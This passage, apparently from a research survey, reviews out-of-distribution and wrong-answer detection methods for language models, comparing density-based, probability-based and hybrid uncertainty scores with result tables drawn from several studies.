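Much recent work on language models aims to detect wrong answers, which is failure detection rather than OOD detection. A question such as "Who will win the next election?" may closely resemble the training data even though the model has no reliable answer. A model may also correctly answer an easy sum written in a format unlike any in its training data.

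*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares uncertainty scores by how well they predict answer quality. Only four of the 29 methods it lists need training data, and all four use density estimates, which matches the pattern for image classifiers. One of the four, HUQ, combines a density score with output probabilities.

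The prediction rejection ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the worst-scoring ones are discarded. It is 1 if answers are discarded in the best possible order, 0 if the order is random and negative if it is worse than random. The table groups results from two models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, by answer length in characters. The degree-matrix score measures how well several answers from the model to the same prompt agree in meaning.

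| Score | Needs training data? | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | Over 210 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | No | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Degree matrix | No | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.12 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| HUQ with Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The poor results for distances are weak evidence about their ability to flag unfamiliar prompts, because most of the inputs were familiar. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset for methods that need fitting and tested on the same dataset. Ren and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance on the output did much better on a wider mix of texts. On XSum alone, its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was only 0.053, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. When they added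 texts from other datasets, the correlations were 0.385 and 0.300. A hybrid that added the two scores' percentile ranks did better than either, at 0.415.

Work on hidden states in 2026 has also concentrated on answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each next-token prediction as a classification and adapts OOD scores to find errors in reasoning, without a training stage. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that adding hidden states to a strong detector that already uses the output raised AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points for open-ended answers and 3.9 for multiple choice.

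Detectors of wrong answers can themselves be unreliable on OOD data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a detector trained on the hidden states of Qwen3 models. It usually outperformed a simple linear detector on questions from its training datasets. When the researchers trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third, only one of the three combinations gave a clearly meaningful result.

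### Which image findings have been tested on text?

| Finding from image classifiers | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Confidence misses changes that don't affect the prediction | Supported by Arora and colleagues, in small models |
| Density models can favour simple OOD inputs | Supported for repetitive text |
| Combining the families can help | Supported by Ren and colleagues for predicting quality; mixed in LM-Polygraph |
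| Pretraining favours regularity-based methods | No paired test in these studies |
| Dividing features by their length improves Mahalanobis | Not among Hofmann and colleagues' baselines |
| Gradients of ID data lie near a small subspace | Not tested in these studies |

The results on pretraining are suggestive at best. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, distances had a clear advantage only with PEGASUS, which was pretrained, unlike the translation models. That fits the pattern Seleznova and colleagues reported for images, but PEGASUS was also tested on a different task, so pretraining may not explain the difference. Ren and colleagues found that distances beat perplexity on most translation sets even without pretraining.

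Fine-tuning may also matter. Ganguly and colleagues cite Uppaal and co-authors, who found that pretrained language models cluster texts cleanly by domain and that fine-tuning for a task breaks up these clusters. Seleznova and colleagues fine-tuned all their pretrained networks, so their experiments can't separate the two effects.

PEGASUS and the translation models also differ from most current chat models in having a separate encoder for the input. Most chat models use only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence. Hofmann and colleagues ran one test on a decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Ganguly and colleagues adapted ReAct and ViM to text but applied them to vectors from a separate encoder, so their comparison doesn't test how a chat model itself responds to unfamiliar prompts.

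GradPCA would need further changes. Free text has no classes, so an operator would have to cluster the reference prompts before fitting GradPCA. Memory could also be a problem, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 features, each direction in the last layer's gradient space has about 410 million entries and takes 1.6 GB.
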